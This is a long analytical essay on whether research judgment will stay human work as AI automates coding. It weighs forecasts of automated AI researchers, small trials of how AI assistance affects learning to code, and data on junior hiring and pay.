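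Su also objects that many people use "taste" to mean whatever AI can't do yet. If AI learns to design a good interface, they redefine taste as knowing which apps people want. On that definition, taste can never be automated, but this doesn't help predict anyone's career. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming the task in advance. Africa did so for formalisation, and his forecast will be wrong if, before September 2027, AI can reliably tell which definition captures a concern.

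Anthropic suggests the opposite, that taste may be just another ability AI lacks for now. Its main evidence is that every ability it can measure has improved along the same curve. But judgment is hard to measure, and the abilities Anthropic can measure are probably the easiest to check. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that this might take a new idea as important as the transformer, but it considers this unlikely.

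Su's other argument is harder to answer. He accepts that someone with the taste of Steve Jobs will become more valuable, but thinks hardly anyone has such taste and most people who believe they do are wrong. He is writing about products, but there is some reason to suspect the same of research, since the safety researchers' first impressions of proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Africa likewise expects the returns to go to senior researchers with good taste. Even if Africa is right about the lag, a junior researcher may not benefit from it.

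### Dates for an automated researcher

OpenAI has the best-known target. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal with a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own data, researchers' use of agents grew across the stages of research between January and August, but they still rarely used them for high-level planning.

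OpenAI has kept the same target date but described the goal in different ways. In June 2026, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that by March 2028 AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats this as a retreat from full automation. In September, the company again spoke of an automated AI researcher by that date. If AI does most of the work while people choose the direction, OpenAI could reasonably say it had met its target, even though it had not automated research judgment.

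The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects more and sooner. In August 2026, the most bullish of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. In November, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Different methods gave them different dates:

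| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

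The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from one company. The last method uses the kind of informal poll in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence. The group has also been badly surprised, since less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

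Lifland and colleagues count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather have only them than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A company might make that choice because thousands of agents work quickly and never stop, even if each had worse judgment than the people it replaced. That company could still gain from adding a few people to choose research directions. The forecast therefore doesn't give a date at which human judgment stops being useful.

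Some forecasts put the relevant abilities further off. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments, a skill that would let a researcher skip those with obvious results. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. In a separate calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn's faster estimate of progress in taste moved the forecast for superintelligence in Kokotajlo's August model from mid-2030 to late 2028. But that calculation relies on the disputed assumption that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments.

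A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, after nearly all of these dates. Africa said only that formalisation and strategic judgment would remain human work for 18 months. That is much more useful to someone deciding which projects to fund next year than to this student, even if Africa is right about the order in which AI will acquire these skills.

People may also keep some decisions because they want to, whatever AI can do. In the post that The Decoder describes, Altman and Pachocki wrote that a "key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing," and they called automating everything dangerous and unfulfilling. A company that followed this principle would still need people, though not many, to set its research agenda after AI could set a better one.

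## Whether judgment can be learned without writing code

If people keep choosing research directions for some years, someone will have to learn to choose them well. Most of today's senior researchers learned this while writing and debugging their own experiments. A newcomer who leaves that work to agents may finish more studies but never learn when to distrust a 5-point drop in accuracy.

This worry assumes that coding practice caused the seniors' good judgment, but the two may only be correlated. It is easy to imagine how coding could teach judgment, since someone who once lost a week to a scoring program that rejected correct answers will probably check the next one before believing a surprising result. But during the years they spent coding, senior researchers also saw hundreds of experimental results, argued with supervisors and had papers rejected, all of which could have improved their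 judgment. People who couldn't code often left the field or never entered it, so nearly all senior AI researchers would be programmers even if programming had taught them nothing about research.

The claim that writing code builds judgment is more plausible for some kinds of judgment than for others. Debugging teaches people how experiments go wrong, which helps them decide which results to trust. It teaches them much less about which questions people need answered. Dehaene and Naccache could improve Anthropic's account of its models because they had spent decades studying brains.

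A direct test would randomly assign some new researchers to delegate their coding, then compare both groups' research decisions several years later. The available trials are much shorter, and they measure how well people understand code, not how well they do research.

### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports one such trial, run through an Anthropic fellowship programme. The participants were 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then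 took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Its reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so AI probably did reduce learning, but the trial was too small to estimate the effect precisely. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience.

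The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the others, and the difference could easily be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The design may also have hidden some of AI's advantage. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, while several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure learning about Trio, so they added syntax hints to the main trial.

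The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions. The typical participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and participants had to correct the misunderstanding before they could continue. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the group without AI learned more because it had to work through more errors. The trial didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI access, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

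They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
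| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. So using AI didn't necessarily mean learning less. But nobody assigned people to these groups, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

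Nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it. Retyping took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores. If coding practice does build understanding, the useful part is probably working out what code to write and why it fails.

### What later studies add

Participants spent an hour with one library, which is very different from spending years on research. They took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it doesn't show what they would remember a month later, or whether the AI group would catch up after using Trio a few more times. They received a flat $150 and had no need to know Trio afterwards. Someone who depended on it at work might have asked more questions. The quiz also tested knowledge of Trio, which a researcher can lack and still have excellent judgment.

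GPT-4o in a chat window also left people with more to do than a coding agent would. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gives this some support. It compared agents with a chatbot among 59 computer science students at two American colleges. Students using agents were productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder for them to extend in a second task. A researcher faces a similar task when a first experiment suggests another.

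In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and finished in about two thirds of the time taken by students without it, who scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the others. At a follow-up, 41% of the AI group and 4% of the others couldn't recall any line. Remembering exact lines matters little in research, but people who can't recall any of their code may also have forgotten the decisions in it.

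Other trials found no loss. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2023 trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which 69 novices aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did far better during training. They scored 61.3% on a test without AI, compared with 62.9% for the others, and a week later they may have been slightly better at modifying code. The paper also describes a trial in which students with ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unassisted skills test in virtual reality. AI can clearly help people learn some things, so its effect probably depends on what it does for them.

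*AI Cosmos* (2026) tested this more directly in a trial of a teaching system with 54 learners. One group used an ordinary AI assistant, another used an AI teacher that withheld complete solutions, and the third used an AI that also withheld them but came with a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The workbench group improved most, among both learners who started with low scores and those who started with high ones. Its advantage over the AI teacher group is the best evidence here that running and debugging code helps people learn, beyond the benefit of having to think for themselves. But the evidence is about learning to program, each group had fewer than 20 people, and the system's developers ran the trial.

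The longest study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), is observational. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite contests. These contests may select people who use AI to extend their practice rather than replace it, or strong programmers might improve steadily however they practise. Patterns in practice records are also only indirect evidence of AI use.

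A review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education found superficial learning from over-reliance in about two thirds of them, according to *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026). Another review found that most studies of AI-personalised computing courses lasted a single semester, so *It's Complicated* (2026) describes the evidence on long-term retention as limited. Those studies are much shorter than a doctorate, which takes about ten semesters.

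### More experiments, less understanding

Neel Nanda, who mentors researchers in interpretability, thinks people learn most of their research taste from feedback, though talent also matters. He compares this to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and improves as it sees more examples. Researchers get few examples because feedback is slow. They may learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months or years to learn whether the question was good. He therefore advises newcomers to master the skills with fast feedback first, including coding, and to rely on mentors to choose projects.

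On this account, code matters partly because it provides quick feedback, which could also come from other sources. A mentor, for example, can judge a project long before its results are in. Nanda suggests predicting what the mentor will say and investigating every surprise. This requires a mentor, and newcomers will have more trouble finding one if companies hire fewer newcomers.

His account also supports the strongest argument for delegating code. If people learn from outcomes and agents shorten the time from idea to result, a newcomer with agents can see many more outcomes. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can finish 20 of the 100-hour projects described earlier. With agents, each project takes 46 hours, so the same person can finish about 43.

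How much newcomers learn from their projects depends on whether they understand the results. Suppose someone who writes all their own code finishes 20 projects a year and correctly works out why 80% of them succeeded or failed. That gives them 16 sound lessons. A newcomer who finishes 43 projects a year with agents would learn as much by correctly explaining only 37% of the outcomes.

But a wrong explanation can be worse than none. In the flattery study, a newcomer who never suspects the scoring program will conclude that flattery training damages a model's knowledge, and may spend the next year on questions based on that conclusion. If each wrong lesson cancels out a sound one, the person who writes the code has a net gain of 12 sound lessons a year (16 minus 4). To match that, the newcomer with agents has to be right about 64% of the time.

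In Anthropic's trial, the AI group's quiz score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. If delegation reduced a newcomer's understanding of research results by the same proportion, they would explain 60% of outcomes correctly instead of 80%. They would still learn about 26 sound lessons a year, compared with 16 for the hand-coder. But if each wrong lesson cancelled a sound one, their net gain would be only about 9, compared with 12 for the hand-coder. This suggests that the extra outcomes make up for a loss of this size only if wrong lessons do little harm. It can't settle the matter, because a quiz about Trio is a poor stand-in for understanding experiments.

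Newcomers could ask the agent why an experiment failed, and its answer will often be right. But in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents abandoned reasonable hypotheses after weak tests. A newcomer who accepted explanations based on such tests would learn to give up too early, and would lack the experience to doubt them.

Agents also can't speed up the slowest feedback, which is whether other researchers use a result. If that takes two years to find out, a doctoral student first gets this feedback in the third year, however quickly the code was written. Running more projects will bring more feedback by the fifth year, but the student will have chosen all of those projects before getting any. Faster coding should therefore help people learn to design experiments more than it helps them learn to choose questions.

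### What students and developers report

Graduate students discuss this trade-off online. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54 of the 1,383 discussions found in an April 2026 search of five research forums on Reddit. Writing code was the most discussed use of AI, ahead of writing text.

Commenters objected less to using AI than to accepting its output unchecked. Several pointed out that checking requires the skills people fail to develop when they delegate. One had seen junior engineers produce decent code by prompting and then fail when they had to debug something new, and concluded that "you can't outsource the struggle and still get the skill". Others tried to divide the work between themselves and AI. One wrote the evaluation code and other parts that determine whether results are correct, and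 had agents tidy up the rest.

A few comments were about judgment itself. One researcher advised against using AI to develop hypotheses or evaluate results, because doing that work themselves had taught them the subject and given them the conviction to defend their conclusions. Some students with dyslexia or ADHD said AI made research work accessible to them, so a rule against delegation would hurt them more than others.

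The accounts are pseudonymous, and the commenters include supervisors and people in industry as well as students. Four discussions supplied 80 of the 122 excerpts about programming skills. People post more readily about problems than about routine success. The review is therefore useful for learning what worries people, but much less useful for estimating how many students are losing skills.

Surveys reach more people but use less precise questions. In the 2026 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, 59% of 30,903 respondents said they intentionally avoid AI at work or school, according to IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*. IT Brew lists losing job skills among the top reasons, at 17%. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* gives the same percentage for developers who fear AI may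 replace them. Because these are different worries, the 17% is weak evidence about how many developers avoid AI to protect their skills.

The avoidance must be mostly selective, because TechRadar also reports that only 17.2% of developers don't use AI tools. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 42% of developers use AI but sometimes deliberately avoid it. Many also use AI to learn. According to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*, 52% of respondents had learned a new coding skill or language in 2026, and about 53% named AI code generators among the ways they did so.

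Universities may have a little more time to decide what to delegate. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey from April, 28% of academic researchers used AI agents every day, compared with 38% of students and 40% of developers.

### Practices that may preserve learning

Newcomers can keep some of the benefits of coding without writing all the code themselves. The best-supported practice is to run the code and try to fix errors before asking AI for a solution. The workbench trial supports this, as do the many errors that people without AI met and solved in the Trio trial. This support is only moderate because both trials were small and neither measured research skill. Newcomers could follow this practice for code that affects the result, such as a scoring program, and let agents handle the rest, though the only evidence for dividing the work this way is researchers'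 own accounts.

Explaining code before accepting it has weaker support. In the Trio trial, the people who asked questions about AI-written code did well, but there were only five of them, and they chose to ask. de Freitas and colleagues recommend that graduate programmes have students walk through their code or take oral exams, with accommodations for those who need them. In IT Brew, Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, suggests a similar oral defence for developers. These recommendations are sensible, since someone who can't explain the scoring code can't know whether the results are right, but they don't work if the explanation is copied from the agent.

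Nanda recommends writing down a prediction before each experiment and reviewing it afterwards. None of these trials tested this, so the support comes from his experience as a mentor and the general case for feedback. But it takes only a few minutes and guards against hindsight bias. A student who predicted a 1-point drop and sees a 5-point drop has a reason to check the scoring program, while one who predicted nothing can easily decide they expected 5 points all along. Making predictions also means the student still does some of the thinking when an agent does all the coding.

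Reproducing a known result by hand takes much longer, and the evidence for it is indirect. The Trio trial suggests that copying out someone else's code would waste time, so the student should write the code from the description of the experiment, without looking at the original. The published result is then a check that most new research lacks. A student who gets 52% accuracy where the paper reports 70% knows that something is probably wrong, and has to find out whether it is the data, the scoring or the paper.

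## What hiring and pay show so far

Newcomers can learn from mentors and difficult projects only if somebody hires them. Employers' choices are also evidence about which skills will last, because each of the three competing answers implies a different pattern of hiring and pay.

### What each answer predicts

| Answer | Whom employers should hire | Whose pay should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment keeps its value longer than engineering | Fewer people to write code, however experienced, and more who can choose questions and design studies, including some who can't program | People with good judgment, whatever their coding skill |
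| Good judgment depends on engineering knowledge | Fewer beginners and more experienced engineers | People who have both |
| AI automates both | Fewer people of either kind | Nobody's for long |

The third answer is hard to rule out early on, because in Restrepo's model pay for judgment could soar shortly before it collapses.

The first two answers are also hard to tell apart, because most studies compare junior workers with senior ones. Senior people usually have more engineering knowledge and better judgment, so a shift towards them fits both answers. It would be more informative to know whether laboratories are hiring people who have only one of these strengths, such as a statistician who designs excellent experiments but can't program.

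Most of the data also concern occupations other than research. The large datasets mostly cover programmers and software engineers, along with millions of accountants, receptionists and customer service staff. Programmers mainly turn specifications into code, and software engineers also design and maintain systems, while researchers use software to answer questions.

### The 19% gap among young workers

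The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two fifths with people of the same age in the other three fifths.

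Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that one in five young workers was laid off. Employment in exposed jobs fell mostly because firms hired fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left those jobs fell.

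By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap barely changes when the researchers exclude computer occupations, so it concerns white-collar work in general. Coding agents can't be its main cause, though they may have widened it among programmers.

The study's findings on how people use AI are more relevant to research skills. Using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Among 22 to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, and the link weakened with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use.

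Experienced workers' employment also grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. Much of research judgment is tacit, so this is mildly encouraging for people who have it. But the researchers' index of tacit knowledge also includes mechanical knowledge and conflict resolution, so it is a very rough measure of research judgment.

A main weakness of the comparison is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have had a bad few years for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by 9 points when the researchers account for each occupation's share of graduates. They point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI may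 be best at the knowledge people learn in formal education.

The ADP sample may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between those two fifths was 13 points in the ADP data and only 2 points in a large census survey. But the two sources agreed closely, at 23 and 21 points, in professional, information and financial services, the industries most relevant to software and AI research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

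### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are also among the easiest to do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work across 683 occupations, with software developers near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom. Working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so a company with many remote staff might prefer experienced people even without generative AI.

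Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Considered alone, each standard deviation increase in exposure to AI predicted a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they also included remote work, AI's effect shrank to 0.41 points. Remote work's effect shrank less, from 1.69 points alone to 1.42 with AI included.

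When two possible causes are this closely related, the one measured more accurately tends to look more important. Remote work is measured by how often employers offered it in 2021 and 2022, while AI exposure is a language model's estimate of which tasks AI could speed up. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI measure and found that they would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. But systematic errors, such as underrating tasks that AI only later became able to do, could still matter.

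Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They use payroll data and define juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler take their hiring data mostly from LinkedIn profiles and define juniors by job title and work history. Nobody has established which of these differences explains the disagreement.

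The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause of the decline in junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline started about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Deming's newsletter post, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, suggests that the effects of remote work and AI may be connected, because remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could then take over.

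If remote work explains most of the decline in junior hiring, the decline provides little evidence about which skills AI makes valuable. But Lambert and Schindler do not claim that AI has no effect, and their data end in 2025, before agents wrote most of the code at companies like Anthropic.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), cited in Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. This is compatible with the 19% gap. About 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample worked in exposed occupations in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment in those occupations and a 10% rise in the others leave total employment for the age group only about 2% lower. Unemployment figures also don't count graduates who hoped to become developers but work in shops instead.

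### Firms that adopt AI

Researchers can avoid relying on estimates of exposure to AI by comparing firms that use it with firms that don't. Lambert and Schindler's review describes an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which identified adopters by their job adverts for people to integrate generative AI into the business. Junior employment at these firms declined, mainly because they hired more slowly. But a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which linked surveys of AI use to official employment records, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

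Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and one that already planned to hire fewer juniors has more reason to do so, so the American result could partly reflect those plans. Rost and Stephany cite a study of job adverts in 110 economies that found a relative decline in exposed occupations since ChatGPT. The decline was not significantly larger for junior jobs than for senior ones.

In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany tested employers' reasoning in an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms, half of which had 38 employees or fewer. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. Some were told the work consisted of standardised entry-level tasks, and others that it required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers who imagined the complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point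 scale. They also considered human oversight slightly more important, by 0.15 points.

Firms received one of the two versions at random, so the two groups should otherwise be similar on average, and the difference between them is good evidence that managers consider judgment harder to replace. It doesn't show that managers are right, or what they would do with a real vacancy. Managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both experienced staff and beginners over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff. An expected reduction in both groups is closer to the third answer than a simple shift towards senior people would be.

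### What adverts for software developers ask for

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) compared American adverts for software developers that asked for at most three years' experience with those that asked for four or more. In the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, junior adverts fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. The researchers found a smaller decline in related technical occupations and none in mechanical engineering.

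Employers also started asking for more experience for the same job titles. The remaining junior adverts put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on skills for building AI systems, such as using the programming library PyTorch. Westby and colleagues argue that junior developers do more routine coding, while senior ones do more design, coordination and review. If so, the shift is rough evidence that employers wanted design and verification more than routine coding.

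But the decline came before coding agents, when technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. That slowdown could have reduced junior software adverts without affecting mechanical engineering. Westby and colleagues note that employers also tend to raise their requirements in weak job markets, when they can be choosier. Adverts from this period can't show what employers want now that agents complete whole tasks.

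More recent figures are less detailed. About 35% of entry-level job adverts asked for AI skills in 2026, according to an employers' association cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). The figure does not distinguish between supervising a coding agent and using a chatbot to write emails.

### Little change in base pay

Pay is often a better sign of scarcity than the number of jobs, but so far it has changed much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends by age or exposure to AI. Among new hires, older workers' starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed jobs, which could be the start of a premium for experience. But among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs.

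Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are largest in the occupations most exposed to AI. A laboratory could pay an exceptional researcher mostly in shares, and nothing unusual would appear in the base pay data.

Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a company usually hires one junior developer at $80,000 and another at $120,000. If it stops filling the $80,000 job, its average starting salary for juniors rises from $100,000 to $120,000. This may be why young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a time after ChatGPT's release, a lead that has since narrowed.

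A study by Azar and colleagues found less favourable results for workers. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, average wages at firms exposed to AI fell by 4.5%, with starting wages down 6.3% for junior positions and 5.9% for mid-level ones. The junior and mid-level declines are too similar to suggest a growing premium for a few years' experience. But the study relies on estimates of exposure, so remote work could also have affected these results.

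None of these figures separates the value of coding from that of design, judgment or verification, because a developer's salary pays for all of them. The closest evidence is a study by Mäkelä and colleagues. Rost and Stephany cite it as showing that jobs involving a lot of AI increasingly reward analytical thinking and resilience, but analytical thinking could refer to debugging as easily as to designing an experiment.

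### Hiring for AI safety research

Demand for engineers who work on AI can grow while demand for other work that AI can do falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research showing that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24%. The spread of AI probably created more machine learning programming work than the early chatbots replaced.

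Evidence about researchers themselves is much thinner. The most detailed account is a survey of talent needs in AI safety by MATS Research. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, then analysed the interviews and wrote the report. He describes it as a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". MATS trains junior researchers and helps them find jobs, so it has a stake in some of the report's recommendations, such as more structured references from mentors.

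The interviewees considered senior engineers far more effective with AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and tell the agent how to improve it, while juniors often accept code that somebody later has to rewrite. This fits the second answer, that people need engineering knowledge to direct agents well. But these are impressions, and in Sarkar's data on Cursor users, experience made a much smaller difference to how often people accepted an agent's code.

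Employers wanted both engineering skill and judgment. The skills they found lacking in technical candidates included navigating large codebases and judging how carefully to write code that might be used only once. MATS Research calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It defines taste broadly, to include setting priorities and choosing a project of manageable size.

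The leading AI companies separate research roles from the engineering roles that turn safety ideas into products. They fill the engineering roles largely from existing staff, because those jobs require years of software experience and knowledge of internal systems. Outsiders have a better chance at the research roles, especially if they specialize in an area such as evaluating language models.

In late 2025, the technical organisations interviewed mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most of them expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the everyday experiments. They also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. The evidence that taste will become more valuable therefore comes mainly from their forecasts rather than their hiring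 so far.

Employers also find judgment hard to test. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, which they considered more informative than interviews, qualifications or even publications. Some said a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone can research independently or works well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials so they could assess more people.

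This puts newcomers at a disadvantage even if good judgment is scarce. Employers can test coding in an afternoon, but a newcomer with excellent judgment may need years of results and a well-known mentor to prove it. The interviewees named the shortage of mentors, meaning senior people who can supervise juniors, as a major bottleneck. Employers may therefore pay more for a reputation for good judgment than for the judgment itself.

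### Interest rates, slow adjustment and employers' guesses

Interest rates started rising in March 2022, shortly before junior hiring fell, and Google economists blamed them for the pattern in the ADP data, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow to expand, and beginners suffer most when companies stop expanding. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs stayed at 18 points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect on software companies.

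Senior skills could also look safer than they are because laboratories cut staff slowly. Suppose a laboratory has 100 engineers and agents reduce the number it needs to 60. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the laboratory avoids layoffs, it can go almost five years without hiring anyone. During that time, existing engineers keep their jobs while newcomers can't get hired, even if both groups' skills have lost the same amount of value.

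This probably doesn't fully explain the gap between age groups. If it did, firms would also have cut back on hiring older workers for exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms hired too few young workers to maintain their usual numbers in those jobs, but found no such shortfall among other workers.

Employers can also guess wrong about what they will need. In the autumn survey cited in *The Capability Transfer*, employers planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous class. By spring, they planned to hire 5.6% more. Predicting which research skills will matter in two years is harder still, and MATS Research had not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up. A laboratory that expects agents to do a junior researcher's work next year may stop hiring juniors now, and the hiring data will look the same whether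 or not the agents turn out to be good enough.
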